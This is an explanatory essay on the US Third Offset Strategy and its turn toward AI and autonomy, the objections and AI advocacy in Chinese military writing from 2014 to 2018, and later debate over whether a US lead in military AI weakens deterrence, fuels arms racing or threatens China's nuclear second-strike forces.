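# Chinese military objections to the US Third Offset Strategy and its focus on AI

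## What the Third Offset Strategy was and what stable deterrence means

In November 2014 the US Department of Defense announced the Third Offset Strategy, a plan to offset Chinese and Russian military gains with new technology and new ways of fighting. Within about a year, artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomous systems had become its main focus. US officials said the strategy would strengthen deterrence and make a war between great powers less likely. Chinese military writers argued that it would start an arms race and harm stability between those powers.

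### The first two offsets

Robert Work, who became deputy secretary of defense in May 2014, was the plan's main advocate. He used "offset" to mean a strategy that lets one force overcome or reduce another's advantages, according to *Can America Maintain Its Military-Technology Edge?* (2014), an article from CNAS, the Washington think tank he had just left. He said American planners had used such a strategy twice before, both times against the Soviet Union.

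At the start of the Cold War, the Soviet Union had nearly three times as many conventional ground forces as the United States and its main Western European allies, according to Gentile, Shurkin and colleagues in *A History of the Third Offset, 2014–2018* (2021). President Eisenhower thought that matching them would cripple the American economy, and the European allies could not or would not fill the gap. His administration instead threatened to answer an invasion with nuclear weapons, large and small. In *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015), Work recalled the Davy Crockett, a nuclear munition the size of a football that the army meant to give battalion commanders. As Soviet nuclear forces grew, the Soviet Union became able to absorb a nuclear attack and reply in kind, and an American threat to use nuclear weapons over anything short of a major war became hard to believe.

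In 1973 the Pentagon began a study, the Long-Range Research and Development Planning Program, to look for another answer. According to Work, the study led to a choice between making nuclear weapons more usable and building conventional weapons accurate enough to do the same job. The leadership chose the conventional weapons. Soviet plans called for attacking in successive waves, so that later ones could advance through any gap the first had opened. Guided missiles and bombs, stealth aircraft and better sensors would let NATO find the later waves and destroy them well behind the front. Planners call a system of sensors, command posts and weapons that share data a battle network. Work said that a 1977 demonstration, Assault Breaker, badly shook Soviet planners. Within five years, he said, the head of the Soviet General Staff had concluded that such weapons could stop a Soviet advance as well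 as tactical nuclear weapons could.

Work overstated the evidence when he said of offsetting, "We know it works." Gentile and colleagues point out that the numbered offsets are largely a later invention, and that no Warsaw Pact invasion ever tested the first or the second. The second offset's weapons did help to beat Iraq's army in 1991, but that army was far weaker than the Soviet one. The offsets may have deterred a Soviet invasion, or Soviet leaders may have had no wish to invade.

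### Why US planners wanted a third

By 2014 the weapons of the second offset had spread. Work said that Russia and China were spending heavily to reach rough parity in guided munitions, while the United States had been absorbed in wars in the Middle East for fourteen years. This raised concern about anti-access/area denial (A2/AD), the use of missiles, sensors and other forces to keep an opponent out of a region or hinder it there. Work described anti-access as the difficulty of getting into a theatre of war when the other side can fire as many long-range missiles as US forces can, as far and as accurately. He described area denial as the fight that follows, against conventional forces as advanced as one's own.

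China was the hardest case, partly because of geography. Warships need up to three weeks to reach the South China Sea from the US West Coast and three to five days from Guam, while most of the Chinese forces that would oppose them are already on or near the coast. Bitzinger (2016), in *Third Offset Strategy and Chinese A2/AD Capabilities*, reported that China had acquired five nuclear-powered attack submarines and nearly three dozen modern diesel-electric ones over the previous fifteen years or so. He also listed the DF-21D, an anti-ship ballistic missile, and a growing stock of missiles that put bases on Okinawa and Guam at risk.

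American promises to defend allies in Asia depend on US forces being able to cross the ocean and fight when they arrive. If Chinese missiles made the crossing too dangerous, the allies and Beijing might stop believing those promises. Gentile and colleagues report that defence planners perceived a decline in the US military advantage, but did not use intelligence assessments to check how large the decline really was.

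### From a long list of technologies to AI

Work took the idea of a third offset from a talk by Paul Kaminski, who had helped to develop stealth technology, and called for one in a speech at the National Defense University in August 2014. Chuck Hagel, the secretary of defense, backed the effort in a speech on 3 September. *Pentagon's new technology strategy takes shape* (Fryer-Biggs, 2014) reported that it would include reviving the 1970s research programme. On 15 November Hagel signed a memorandum that created the Defense Innovation Initiative and put Work in charge of it. The same day he told a defence forum in California that he expected the initiative to develop into a third offset strategy. Gentile and colleagues treat that day as the strategy's start.

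The 2014 plans covered many technologies. Hagel's speech, as CNAS (2014) quoted it, singled out robotics, autonomous systems, miniaturization, big data and advanced manufacturing. He did not list AI by name. Three weeks earlier, Robert Martinage had published a more detailed proposal at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a think tank where Work was once a vice-president. According to Bitzinger, Martinage wanted to build on American strengths in unmanned systems, long-range stealth aircraft, undersea warfare and the engineering of complex systems. The hardware included hypersonic weapons, electromagnetic rail guns, a new bomber and sea mines. Bitzinger also listed satellites better able to withstand attack among the capabilities that analysts associated with the strategy.

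Internal studies narrowed the field in 2015. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon on technology, spent that summer on autonomy. Its members told Work that they could not prove it, but believed that AI and autonomy had reached an inflection point. In November 2015, a year after the launch, Work said that the "big idea" was human-machine collaboration and combat teaming, and that it had five building blocks; the transcript is the Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum*. The following month he went through them at more length, with examples:

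- Learning machines handle data, or threats, too fast or too plentiful for people. An aircraft that meets an unfamiliar enemy signal could work out how to counter it during the same mission, where previously the pilot brought the signal home and engineers devised a response some time later.
- Human-machine collaboration uses computers to help people decide. The F-35 fighter gathers information from all around the aircraft and displays it, already sorted, inside the pilot's helmet.
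- Machine-assisted human operations equip the individual soldier, for instance with wearable electronics or an exoskeleton. Work compared the idea to the warning a car gives when it drifts out of its lane.
- Human-machine combat teams pair crewed and uncrewed vehicles. The army's Apache helicopter already worked with the Gray Eagle drone.
- Networked autonomous weapons keep working under electronic and cyber attack. The Pentagon was modifying an existing guided bomb so that it could find its target with no GPS signal.

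A learning network would connect all five. In a scenario Work imagined, seven missiles are fired at a group of warships. One flies high, observes how the ships defend themselves and sends back anything new. A machine works out how to change the missiles' software, a commander approves the change, and the next seven missiles carry the new version.

Work described the fifth item inconsistently. In November he said "autonomous weapons", and in December he said "semi-autonomous" and then, a few minutes later, "autonomous" again. He also said that only humans should decide when to use lethal force, but he allowed for machines acting alone against incoming missiles or cyber attacks. A foreign reader of the transcripts could have concluded that the programme was either cautious or ambitious.

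By May 2016 the emphasis on AI was explicit. In remarks that appear in Defense One's *DOD's Third Offset Strategy* (2016), Work said the strategy was at its core a hypothesis that advances in AI and autonomy would open a new era of people and machines fighting together. Gentile and colleagues found that Pentagon leaders held contradictory views of the strategy. Some named AI and autonomous vehicles, while others, and sometimes Work himself, cared little which technologies prevailed as long as commanders had new ways of fighting to go with them.

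Funding for the Third Offset was modest. Ashton Carter, who succeeded Hagel in February 2015, requested $72 billion for all research and development in fiscal year 2017. That was less than 1 percent more than the year before after inflation, according to *What Next for the Third Offset Strategy?* (2017), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. Work said in December 2015 to expect about $12 billion to $15 billion in that budget for wargames, experiments and demonstrations. Bitzinger wondered how much of the strategy was rebranding, since many of its projects had begun years earlier. Brookings' *Technology and the third offset foster innovation* described it as more open-ended than the first two offsets, with no known end state. For most of its existence, the Third Offset was a declared intention and a research effort that had produced few new weapons, so foreign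 observers had to judge it largely by what officials said.

Officials did not promise a permanent lead. Work said that AI research was mostly commercial and that its results would be available to everybody. He contrasted this with the electronics of the 1970s, which he thought the Soviet Union could never have matched. He expected "fast followers" and was content with that as long as the United States stayed a fast leader.

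The label faded after the change of administration in January 2017. In December, the Congressional Research Service noted that James Mattis, the new defense secretary, did not use it. Mattis told the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff that the Third Offset was a method for getting new capabilities, not a strategy. Work left in July 2017. His successor, Patrick Shanahan, chaired the steering panel only once, and it last met in the summer of 2018. Much of the thinking survived in the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made competition with China and Russia the Pentagon's first concern. Gentile and colleagues conclude that the Third Offset ended in large part because Work had succeeded. Their conclusion warrants some caution because they relied heavily on interviews with the people who had run the effort, and the Pentagon's history office sponsored their study. They also say it is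 too early to tell whether the strategy offset any Chinese or Russian capability.

### Deterrence, stability and the security dilemma

Deterrence means discouraging an attack, either by punishment or by denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens severe retaliation. Eisenhower's nuclear threat, for example, was meant to make a Soviet advance ruinous for Moscow even if nothing stopped the tanks. Deterrence by denial convinces the attacker that the attack would fail. NATO planners hoped to do this in the 1980s by showing that they could destroy the later waves of Soviet forces before those forces reached the front.

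Work described the Third Offset as deterrence by denial, limited to conventional (non-nuclear) forces. A 2017 study by the research organisation CNA quoted the official aim as a jump in performance that would "strengthen conventional deterrence". But Bitzinger complained that supporters of the strategy also spoke of deterrence by punishment, without explaining how they would make the threat credible. China's A2/AD forces complicate the strategy too, because they are a form of denial directed at American intervention. To persuade Beijing that an attack on Taiwan would fail, US commanders would first have to persuade it that these forces could not keep the US out.

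Strategic stability is a condition in which rivals have little reason to strike first in a crisis (crisis stability) or to build more or better weapons in peacetime (arms-race stability). If two states keep their missiles on open launch pads, crisis stability is weak because each has a reason to fire before the other does. Arms-race stability is weak when, for example, one state's new missile defences lead the other to build extra missiles to get through them.

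Nuclear powers have long relied for much of their crisis stability on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The standard example is a missile submarine that stays hidden at sea while its home port is bombed. Work assumed that US rivals had this ability or soon would. Following the political scientist John Mearsheimer, he defined a great power as a state that can put up a serious conventional fight against the strongest power and has a nuclear deterrent that can survive a first strike. In December 2015 he said that Russia and China either met this definition or were well on their way to meeting it.

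A security dilemma arises when one state's steps to protect itself make another less safe and prompt it to respond. A2/AD is an example. China builds missiles to keep American forces away from its coast, and US planners, who see their promises to allies weakening, look for ways to get past those missiles. Chinese planners then see the United States preparing to break their defences. A later Hoover Institution paper described the security dilemma between the two countries as severe and apparently worsening, with mistrust and misperception adding to it.

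Work also used the word "stability". In *An Interview with Robert O. Work* (Eliason, 2017), he said that the United States sought "comprehensive strategic stability", by which he meant avoiding a major war between large powers. His definition concerns the outcome, whereas the usual one concerns the incentives on each side. A commanding US lead might bring stability in Work's sense for years, because no rival dared to attack. The situation would still be unstable in the usual sense if the lead gave the weaker side good reason to build more weapons in peacetime, or to use the ones it had early in a crisis, before it lost them.

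## What Chinese military writers said about the strategy, 2014 to 2018

Chinese military writers began commenting on the Third Offset within weeks of Hagel's announcement. Most objected to the American pursuit of military superiority in general and treated AI, if they mentioned it, as one technology among many. Those who focused on AI mostly wanted the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to adopt it quickly.

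### Fan Gaoyue's account

The fullest account in English comes from Fan Gaoyue, a retired PLA senior colonel. Fan had been a director and chief specialist at the Academy of Military Science, which formulates the PLA's strategy and doctrine. Fan (2017), in *A Chinese Perspective on the US Third Offset Strategy*, wrote that "hundreds of papers" on the subject had appeared in Chinese newspapers and journals since 2014, and sorted their views into three:

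- The strategy is a trap to draw China and Russia into a military competition that favours the United States.
- It is a hoax to cover American weaknesses.
- It is a real attempt to strengthen US technological superiority and to protect the United States and its allies.

Fan's list shows the range of Chinese opinion but not which view was most common, because Fan did not say how many papers took each view. Fan cited only two journal issues for the list, both from 2015.

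The idea that the strategy was a trap comes closest to the objection that it would start an arms race, and Fan called it an "arms race" in the opening summary. But the main fear was that China would lose. Fan wrote that the second offset had contributed to the collapse of the Soviet economy, and that China and Russia would not "follow the track of the overturned cart". On this view, the danger is ruinous spending, which China can avoid by declining to compete. An argument about arms-race stability would require the stronger claim that the American build-up left China no safe way to decline. Anyone who thought the strategy was a hoax had even less reason to expect a race, since China would not need to spend heavily to answer a bluff.

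Fan thought the strategy reflected American anxiety about relative economic decline, a changing world order, a more confident China and a more assertive Russia. In Fan's view, the United States wanted to keep its military superiority and deter both countries from challenging its hegemony. Fan accepted that the strategy "may well deter potential adversaries", but doubted that it would work as well as the first two offsets, because the Soviet Union had been a clear enemy, while China was a partner, or at most a potential adversary, with an economy already about two-thirds the size of the American one. Fan also thought that weapons do not decide wars, and that the Pentagon might get better results for less money by investing in the skills and fighting spirit of its people.

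*The Gathering Pacific Storm* (Cheung and Mahnken, 2018) includes a longer version of Fan's 2017 piece as a chapter. In 2017 Fan had written only that applying an old strategy to new conditions "might lead to different outcomes". In the chapter, Fan added that it might "turn a cooperative partner into a potential adversary or a real adversary". This is a security-dilemma argument, but Fan did not develop it. The chapter also describes American plans to stop an enemy offensive by "rapid strike" if deterrence failed, and a large programme of work on US nuclear forces. Fan did not discuss whether such plans might push Chinese commanders to fire early in a crisis.

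Fan forecast that China would respond with asymmetric methods rather than "tit-for-tat", and would develop the technologies it needed most, probably in aerospace, cyberspace, unmanned systems and undersea warfare. Fan had named the same four fields among those in which the United States was seeking an advantage, so this response is hard to distinguish from competing.

Both versions barely mention AI. The 2017 paper lists five areas of technology in which the Pentagon sought superiority: space, undersea, air strike, air and missile defence, and "new concept" weapons. The last includes 3D printing, lasers, electromagnetic guns, automated unmanned weapons and "smart weapons", but Fan did not use the term "artificial intelligence". The term appears once in the 2018 chapter's account of the strategy, listed between computers and 3D printing.

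Fan's sources probably explain this. The chapter relies on Hagel's speeches, a January 2015 speech by Work, and Robert Martinage's think-tank proposal of October 2014. Fan treated Martinage's main proposal, a worldwide surveillance and strike network, as if the US government had adopted it. The notes do not cite Work's speeches of November and December 2015, so Fan was describing the strategy largely as it stood before AI became central to it.

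### Early reactions in Chinese

*Chinese Perceptions of the "Third Offset Strategy"* (Wood, 2016), a survey for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, covers several of the earliest articles. It lists one by Hu Xin in the December 2014 issue of the magazine *Modern Military*, but gives only the title, "Hope or Fantasy". That title suggests doubt about whether the strategy would work, but does not show whether Hu thought it dangerous.

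Ye Jianjun, a professor at the PLA's academy of international relations, attacked the Defense Innovation Initiative in the first 2015 issue of *Contemporary International Relations*. According to Wood's English summary, Ye called it a product of "Cold War thinking" that would disrupt international relations and harm their development. Ye objected to American intentions. Ye wrote the article at least ten months before Work set out the five building blocks, so it could hardly have been an objection to a focus on AI that the Pentagon had not yet announced.

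According to Wood's summary, Wang Peng and Shao Dan, professors at PLA air force colleges, thought the strategy extended parts of existing US policy toward China and would need wide support in the US government because of its cost. They also thought technology spreads too easily for any lead to last, a point Work later largely conceded about AI.

Sources disagree on where and when Wang and Shao published. Wood placed the article in *China Defense Daily* on 15 November 2014. That issue would have gone to press before Hagel spoke in California, though Wang and Shao could have been responding to his September speech. Elsa Kania's paper for the Hoover Institution cites an article by the same pair in *China Youth Daily*, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League. Kania's footnote dates it 15 January 2016, but the accompanying web address contains the date 16 January 2015. Unless Wang and Shao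 wrote two articles, theirs most likely appeared in *China Youth Daily* on 16 January 2015.

Much of what Fan wrote draws on three papers in the fifth issue of *World Military Review* for 2015. A foreign-military-studies department and a branch of the China Association for Military Science publish the journal. Tang Xiaohua and Dan Shijun described the strategy in their subtitle as a reflection of "hegemonic mentality and strategic anxiety", and Fan's account of American anxiety closely follows theirs. Li Jian and Lu Dehong called the strategy a competition strategy "to seek military monopoly".

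The third paper, by Tong Zhen and Zhang Maolin, was more descriptive. Fan's chapter cites it for the claim that the United States was combining denial, punishment, help from allies and nuclear modernisation into a new "compound" form of deterrence against China and Russia. The chapter's only reference to AI comes from the paper's list of American innovations. The papers' titles and the passages Fan used all concern American dominance, and none describes AI as a special danger.

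In 2016 three researchers at a Nanjing institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned missile maker, discussed the technical side of the strategy in the journal *Aerospace Electronic Warfare*. Chen Liling, Zhao Shuang and Wang Liping wrote that the core of the Third Offset was superiority in precision-guided weapons, which depended on electronic warfare. Russian forces had regularly jammed the satellite navigation of Ukrainian units. According to Wood's summary, the researchers thought this had pushed the United States to make its systems more "intelligent" so that they could work despite jamming. They also expected unmanned systems to gain autonomy while staying under human control. They understood the purpose of one of Work's five items, weapons that still function under electronic attack, and saw AI as a way to fix an American weakness. Wood did not report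 any complaint from them about the strategy.

### Writers who put AI first

PLA interest in AI grew quickly after March 2016, when Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania 2017) found that the match led to high-level PLA seminars and convinced influential strategists that AI could help make decisions in war. In August 2016, the Joint Staff Department of the Central Military Commission, the body that commands the PLA, published a commentary in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*. It cited AlphaGo's victory and called for faster progress toward a command system that uses AI.

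*PLA Daily*, the official newspaper of the armed forces, carried articles in the same spirit. The Hoover Institution paper cites several:

- On 5 January 2016 Xiao Tianliang urged readers to seize the initiative in military reform as warfare changed.
- On 8 June 2017 Chen Yufei and Zhou Tao asked whether AI could replace commanders. Kania cites them for the expectation that it would make up for human shortcomings and speed up decisions.
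- On 18 October 2017 an article presented cooperation between people and machines as the typical form of future operations.
- On 14 November 2017 Zhao Ming told readers to "take the fast train" of intelligentization, the PLA's term for building AI into weapons, command, intelligence and training.

These articles are about how the PLA should use AI. Their titles contain no protest against the American programme.

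Li Minghai connected AI to the Third Offset directly in *用智能化应对网络空间战* ("Using intelligentization to respond to cyber warfare"), which Li wrote for the Chinese-language *Global Times* after the US National Defense Strategy of January 2018 came out. Li described the Third Offset as a plan to build AI and other disruptive technologies into the Pentagon's battle networks, raise US conventional deterrence to a new level and set the rules for winning the next war. This description is close to Work's own and shows a better understanding of the strategy's focus on AI than Fan's. Li also called AI an important chip in consolidating American hegemony. Li proposed that "our army" overtake the United States, because an army that misjudged the direction of military technology would face a generational gap and a crisis of national security.

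Zhu Qichao, a professor at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology, warned about AI itself in an article published by the Shanghai news site *The Paper* on 23 June 2017. The headline referred to AI's threat to humanity's "ethical bottom line". The Hoover Institution paper cites the article for the acute risks that come with AI's precision, potential for errors and greater speed. Speed and error affect crisis stability because a mistake is more dangerous when commanders have less time to catch it. But Zhu's concern, as Kania reported it, was with AI in any country's forces.

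The clearest warnings of an arms race in new military technology came from civilians, near the end of the period. In September 2018 a Chinese government research institute for information technology listed arms racing as a risk in a white paper on AI security. Around the turn of 2019, Feng Yujun and Chen Yu wrote in *大国竞逐新军事革命与国际安全体系的未来* ("Great powers' pursuit of the new military revolution and the future of the international security system") that a new kind of arms race was looming and that arms control was collapsing faster. They put AI first among the technologies behind the change. They did not present the problem as something the United States had done to China, because they saw the United States, Russia and China as all racing to keep up.

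The table compares what these writers criticised with the dangers they named.

| Writer | What the writer criticised or stressed | Place of AI | Arms race or crisis instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye, 2015 | American "Cold War thinking" | Absent from Wood's summary | Neither; harm to international relations |
| Wang and Shao, probably 2015 | Cost, and a lead that would not last | Absent from Wood's summary | Neither |
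| *World Military Review* papers, 2015 | US pursuit of dominance | One item in a list | Neither, in the material Fan cited |
| Chen, Zhao and Wang, 2016 | Dependence on electronic warfare | A remedy for jamming | Neither |
| Fan, 2017 and 2018 | US pursuit of superiority | Minor | Arms race, as a trap |
| Zhu, 2017 | Military AI in general | Central | Speed and error, which bear on crises |
| Li, 2018 or soon after | US hegemony | Central | Neither; urges China to overtake |

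### How much weight these texts can bear

Official documents did not repeat the complaint. The Chinese government's 2015 defence white paper noted that "smart" and "unmanned" weapons were becoming more sophisticated, and counted such changes among the "severe challenges" to China's military security. That passage did not name the United States, as Cheung pointed out in the introduction to his book with Mahnken. Cheung described the official attitude to the Third Offset as "wait-and-see", combined with continued work on asymmetric weapons.

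The articles in this section are not enough evidence to attribute an objection to the PLA as a whole. The Joint Staff Department's commentary comes closest to representing the PLA as an institution, and it advocates AI. The editors of *PLA Daily*, an official newspaper, approve its signed articles, but these are still the work of individual officers or scholars. Ye taught at a PLA academy but published in the journal of an institute under the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service. Fan had retired, and the 2017 paper carries a notice that the views are the author's own. Wood wrote that the subject still needed a more thorough study of authoritative publications. Kania found no formal PLA strategy for AI in 2017 and no agreed set of ideas about it.

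Some of the writing may also have been meant to persuade the United States to drop the strategy, whether or not it reflected the writers' own assessment. Fan's paper appeared in English, in a University of California series that the US Army helped to fund. It told American readers that their strategy was unlikely to draw China in, and the later chapter added that the strategy might make China an enemy.

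Articles in Chinese for a specialist audience are better evidence of what their authors believed, though those authors had interests too. Electronic warfare researchers gain if the PLA accepts that electronic warfare is the core of the American plan, and writers who want money for AI gain if American AI looks far ahead. Chinese military writers tended to complain about the strategy in English and urge imitation of it in Chinese. This suggests messaging, but the evidence is weak, partly because Ye complained in Chinese. A PLA officer could also sincerely believe both that the American programme was dangerous and that China had to match it, as one would expect in a security dilemma.

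A 2020 review from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University covers 58 journal articles from 2016 to 2020 on AI and future weapons, written by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities. The review used these articles partly because critics can dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk", meaning talk that has no consequences for the speaker. Journal articles also have few consequences for their writers, but people who work on the technology have less reason than the government to write for foreigners.

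CSET found that these experts thought AI would damage strategic stability, in US-China relations as well as more widely. Their most common arguments were that AI would make leaders likelier to misjudge a situation or let a conflict escalate, and that it might leave a country less able to retaliate. They worried in particular that American AI would overwhelm Chinese air defences, expose command systems to attack or leave China less time to respond. These arguments about crisis stability are much more specific than anything in Fan or in Wood's summary of Ye.

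The review also found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, sometimes by relying on outdated or inaccurate projections. CSET compared this to the Cold War "missile gap", when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in missiles. The experts often cited the gap with the United States as a reason to speed up Chinese research. Their fear could have been sincere even if it rested on a wrong estimate, and it could still have fed an arms race.

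The sample consists of articles about AI, so it cannot show how much AI mattered to people reacting to the Third Offset as a whole. It also runs to 2020, by which time both countries were discussing military AI far more openly. The review makes it likely that Chinese specialists worried about AI and stability by the end of the decade, but it does not show that the writers of 2014 and 2015 already did.

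Chinese scholars did not all come to share this view either. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020) argued in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* ("The impact of AI technology on the form of war and its strategic significance") that AI strengthens conventional deterrence and does not affect nuclear stability. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), however, argued in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击* ("The impact of US military AI on China–US strategic stability") that American military AI damages both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

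## Whether a lead in military AI weakens deterrence

Few of the Chinese writers of 2014 to 2018 explained how an American lead would make war more likely. Several Chinese scholars have tried to explain this since 2020, but they disagree with one another about as much as they disagree with Washington. Those who object expect AI to start an arms race that neither side can monitor, to expose China's nuclear missiles, and to speed up decisions so much that nobody has time to catch a mistake. These arguments are separate, and all three could hold even if the American lead discouraged a deliberate attack.

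### The case for a lead

"This is all about deterrence," Work said in December 2015. He wanted technology well ahead of any rival's, units and doctrine that could exploit it, and demonstrations of both. This was deterrence by denial, and he wanted it to work even against an attack that would succeed at first. In *Remarks by Deputy Secretary Work on Third Offset Strategy*, an April 2016 speech in Brussels, he said such attacks worried him because Russia and China were developing ways to reach their goals in their own regions before the United States and its allies could respond.

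In the same speech, Work said that the strategy was about "preserving the peace, not fighting wars", and that superior forces would make the chance of war "infinitesimally small". If the American technological margin kept shrinking, he said, "you undermine deterrence first; you increase crisis instability". Chinese critics, by contrast, blame the American lead itself for instability. Work was still giving the same reasons in December 2016, when he described the strategy as an attempt to keep as much "conventional overmatch" as possible, meaning clear superiority without nuclear weapons (Brookings 2016).

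This argument is good for an attack that Beijing might launch because it expected to win, but weaker for one it might launch for fear of losing its missiles or command posts. Work expected nuclear deterrence to prevent escalation, but in Brussels he was describing the balance with Russia, in which each side could devastate the other. China had about 290 warheads in 2019 and the United States had 6,185, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures cited by Jia and Wang.

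Work had a second, more speculative argument. According to Pellerin (2015), a reporter for the Pentagon's news service, Work thought that forcing an authoritarian rival to copy the strategy's organisation and ways of fighting would change its armed forces and eventually its society, making war less likely. On this view, Chinese imitation is a benefit. But the argument makes deterrence depend on a long chain of reasoning, from a change in how a country's army fights to political change in that country.

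James Hasik, a professor at the US National Defense University, doubted in *Beyond the Third Offset* (2018) that AI would give the United States a lasting lead, since, as Work had admitted, rivals could use the same commercial technology. He accepted that swarms of drones launched from long-range aircraft might make up for an enemy's greater numbers of missiles or tanks. But he thought AI weapons might end up favouring China, because American forces in the western Pacific depend on aircraft carriers, large air bases, ports and great stocks of supplies, which are good targets for autonomous precision weapons. He suggested considering a distant blockade of China's sea trade, which would need no new technology. If Hasik was right, the Third Offset could alarm Beijing without giving the United States a lasting advantage.

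Jia and Wang also think that AI strengthens deterrence, but their reason does not depend on an American lead. Modern forces rely on a limited number of key points, such as command centres, air bases, radars and aircraft carriers. In the western Pacific, China and the United States can each destroy the other's key points, and the prospect of losing them deters both. AI makes cheap drone swarms better at hitting these targets, but it does little to remove either side's need for them, since no swarm can replace an aircraft carrier or a large ground radar. Each side can therefore threaten the other with more damage, which gives both more reason for caution.

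Their argument is weakest in the near term. If both sides' bases are easy to destroy, each has a reason to fire first, as with missiles on open launch pads. Mutual deterrence of this kind requires conventional forces that can survive a first strike and retaliate. Jia and Wang suggest that drone swarms might provide this to a limited degree, but only in the distant future. Until then, AI could strengthen deterrence in peacetime and still leave crisis stability poor. Their argument also assumes that both countries have the technology, so it is a better case for the US having military AI than for the US leading in it.

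### Arms racing

Governments arm against the threat they perceive, which may be larger than the real one. Ding and Jiang write that a government can reduce an exaggerated fear by showing that its intentions are defensive or by letting the other side check its weapons. AI makes both harder. Defensive intentions are harder to show because a drone that scouts can often also attack. Nuclear inspectors can examine launchers, test sites and stocks of nuclear material, but military AI consists largely of software that companies update often and that can run in an ordinary data centre. Even an inspector with full access to the training data and the model's internal settings might be unable to tell what the system would do in a war.

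Suppose the US Navy updates a drone's software so that it can keep searching for ships after losing its radio link. The drone still looks the same in satellite photographs, so Chinese planners have to guess what it can do. They build for the worst case, because underestimating the drone could lose them a battle, while overestimating it seems to cost only money. American planners then see new Chinese weapons, cannot tell what software those weapons run either, and also build for the worst case.

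Elsa Kania described this problem on both sides in the 2019 paper for the Hoover Institution. AI often improves existing equipment in ways that observers cannot see, and the uncertainty can lead each side to overestimate the other and overreact. For example, a Chinese state-owned electronics company flew a swarm of 67 fixed-wing drones, then 119, and by May 2018, 200. Observers can tell little from those numbers about how autonomous the drones were. CSET found that Chinese experts tended to overestimate American military AI, which is consistent with Kania's account.

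Outsiders can still learn a good deal about an AI-enabled weapon from its hardware. Software cannot give a small drone the range or payload of a bomber, and Jia and Wang criticise other researchers for blurring the line between existing AI and science fiction. Planners who know a drone's size and fuel load can estimate an upper limit on the threat it poses. That limit may still be high, because the drone's ability to recognise targets within its range depends on software.

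It is also hard to show that an American lead causes the racing. Huang Zhong (2020), in *智能武器* ("Intelligent weapons"), called a new AI arms race unavoidable, partly because it is difficult to tell whether such weapons are offensive or defensive. Huang's main evidence is a list of American and Russian plans, which shows that governments want military AI but not why they want it. Kania concluded that the Third Offset had intensified China's push for military innovation, but also thought "arms race" an inadequate term for so many different technologies and saw no way to separate competition in AI from the existing military rivalry.

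A new weapon can encourage a rival to race by making older weapons obsolete. Hasik's example is HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own, and so gave Germany some hope of catching up. Germany never outbuilt Britain, and its expensive fleet spent most of the First World War in port. Its experience resembles the trap that Fan Gaoyue warned of.

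Ding and Jiang want international rules on military AI, and they also want China to use AI to make up for its military disadvantage. American planners would probably treat the second aim as a reason to build more.

### The threat to nuclear forces

China keeps part of its nuclear force on trucks that can move and hide. In a conventional war, American commanders would want drones and satellites to find the mobile launchers of China's anti-ship missiles. The same search could find nuclear launchers, even if nobody in Washington intended it. Ding and Jiang think the United States is deliberately pursuing this ability. They cite an account of stealth drones that secretly drop sensors, and of software that uses the data to continuously track an adversary's mobile missiles and their patrol patterns.

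A hypothetical example shows why a modest improvement in tracking could matter. Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers with one missile each. A first strike that destroys 80% of them leaves 20. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 95%, only 5 survive. To keep 20, the country would need 400 launchers, because 5% of 400 is 20.

| Share destroyed (invented) | Survivors out of 100 | Launchers needed to keep 20 |
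|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 100 |
| 90% | 10 | 200 |
| 95% | 5 | 400 |
| 99% | 1 | 2,000 |

Missile defence makes the loss worse. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the attacker's interceptors could stop 5 missiles. If 20 missiles survived the first strike, 15 would get through, but if only 5 survived, none would. Ding and Jiang expect AI to help the United States both find Chinese launchers and improve its missile defences. This could also feed an arms race, because a country that builds 300 more launchers to protect its ability to retaliate may look, from outside, like one preparing to strike first.

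The example assumes that the attacker has enough weapons for every launcher it finds, that new launchers are as easy to find as old ones, and that the defender leaves them in place and waits. Any of these assumptions can be wrong. If the attacker has only enough weapons to destroy 95 launchers, the defender needs 115 to keep 20, far fewer than 400. Decoys, tunnels and more frequent moves might bring the destroyed share back down to 80% without any new launchers. The table also leaves out missile submarines, which would add survivors. The defender could also launch on warning, firing as soon as its sensors detect incoming missiles. Its launchers would then not need to survive, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

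Jia and Wang deny that AI could bring the destroyed share anywhere near these levels. Software can analyse only the signals that sensors pick up. Drones with conventional weapons cannot break a hardened silo and would struggle to find and destroy every truck hidden in the mountain tunnels of a large country. A limited number of underwater drones could not hunt down every missile submarine. Jia and Wang also expect AI to add little to missile defence, which would still depend on expensive interceptors hitting very fast targets. They conclude that second-strike capability survives and that neither side gains a reason to attack first.

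The physical limits are real, but they do not show that deterrence would hold, because the danger in the example begins well before an attacker can find every launcher. It is harder to say whether a handful of surviving launchers would still deter an attack, but they might. If each of the 100 launchers had an independent 5% chance of surviving, the strike would destroy all of them only about six times in a thousand. An American president could not rehearse the attack and would have to rely on an estimate, with several cities at risk if it were wrong.

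Chinese leaders might not find that reassuring, and their fear matters even if it is mistaken. Jia and Wang acknowledge a version of this problem, quoting the Chinese arms-control scholars Zhao Tong and Li Bin. Underwater drones threaten China's attack submarines and its missile submarines equally. If the United States sent them after the attack submarines, Beijing might believe its nuclear deterrent was in danger and respond forcefully, and Washington might take the response as a provocation. This could happen even if the drones could not sink the missile submarines. The scenario is a serious exception to Jia and Wang's conclusion that nuclear stability is safe.

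Huang expects much worse, predicting that better tracking will tempt the leading country to use nuclear threats to extract concessions, and that a country losing a conventional war against AI weapons may turn to tactical nuclear weapons to regain a local advantage. The first prediction holds only if a government trusts its tracking far more than the example would justify. For the second, Huang cites Russia, which relies on tactical nuclear weapons to compensate for conventional weakness. The second prediction fits China less well, because China has a declared policy of not using nuclear weapons first.

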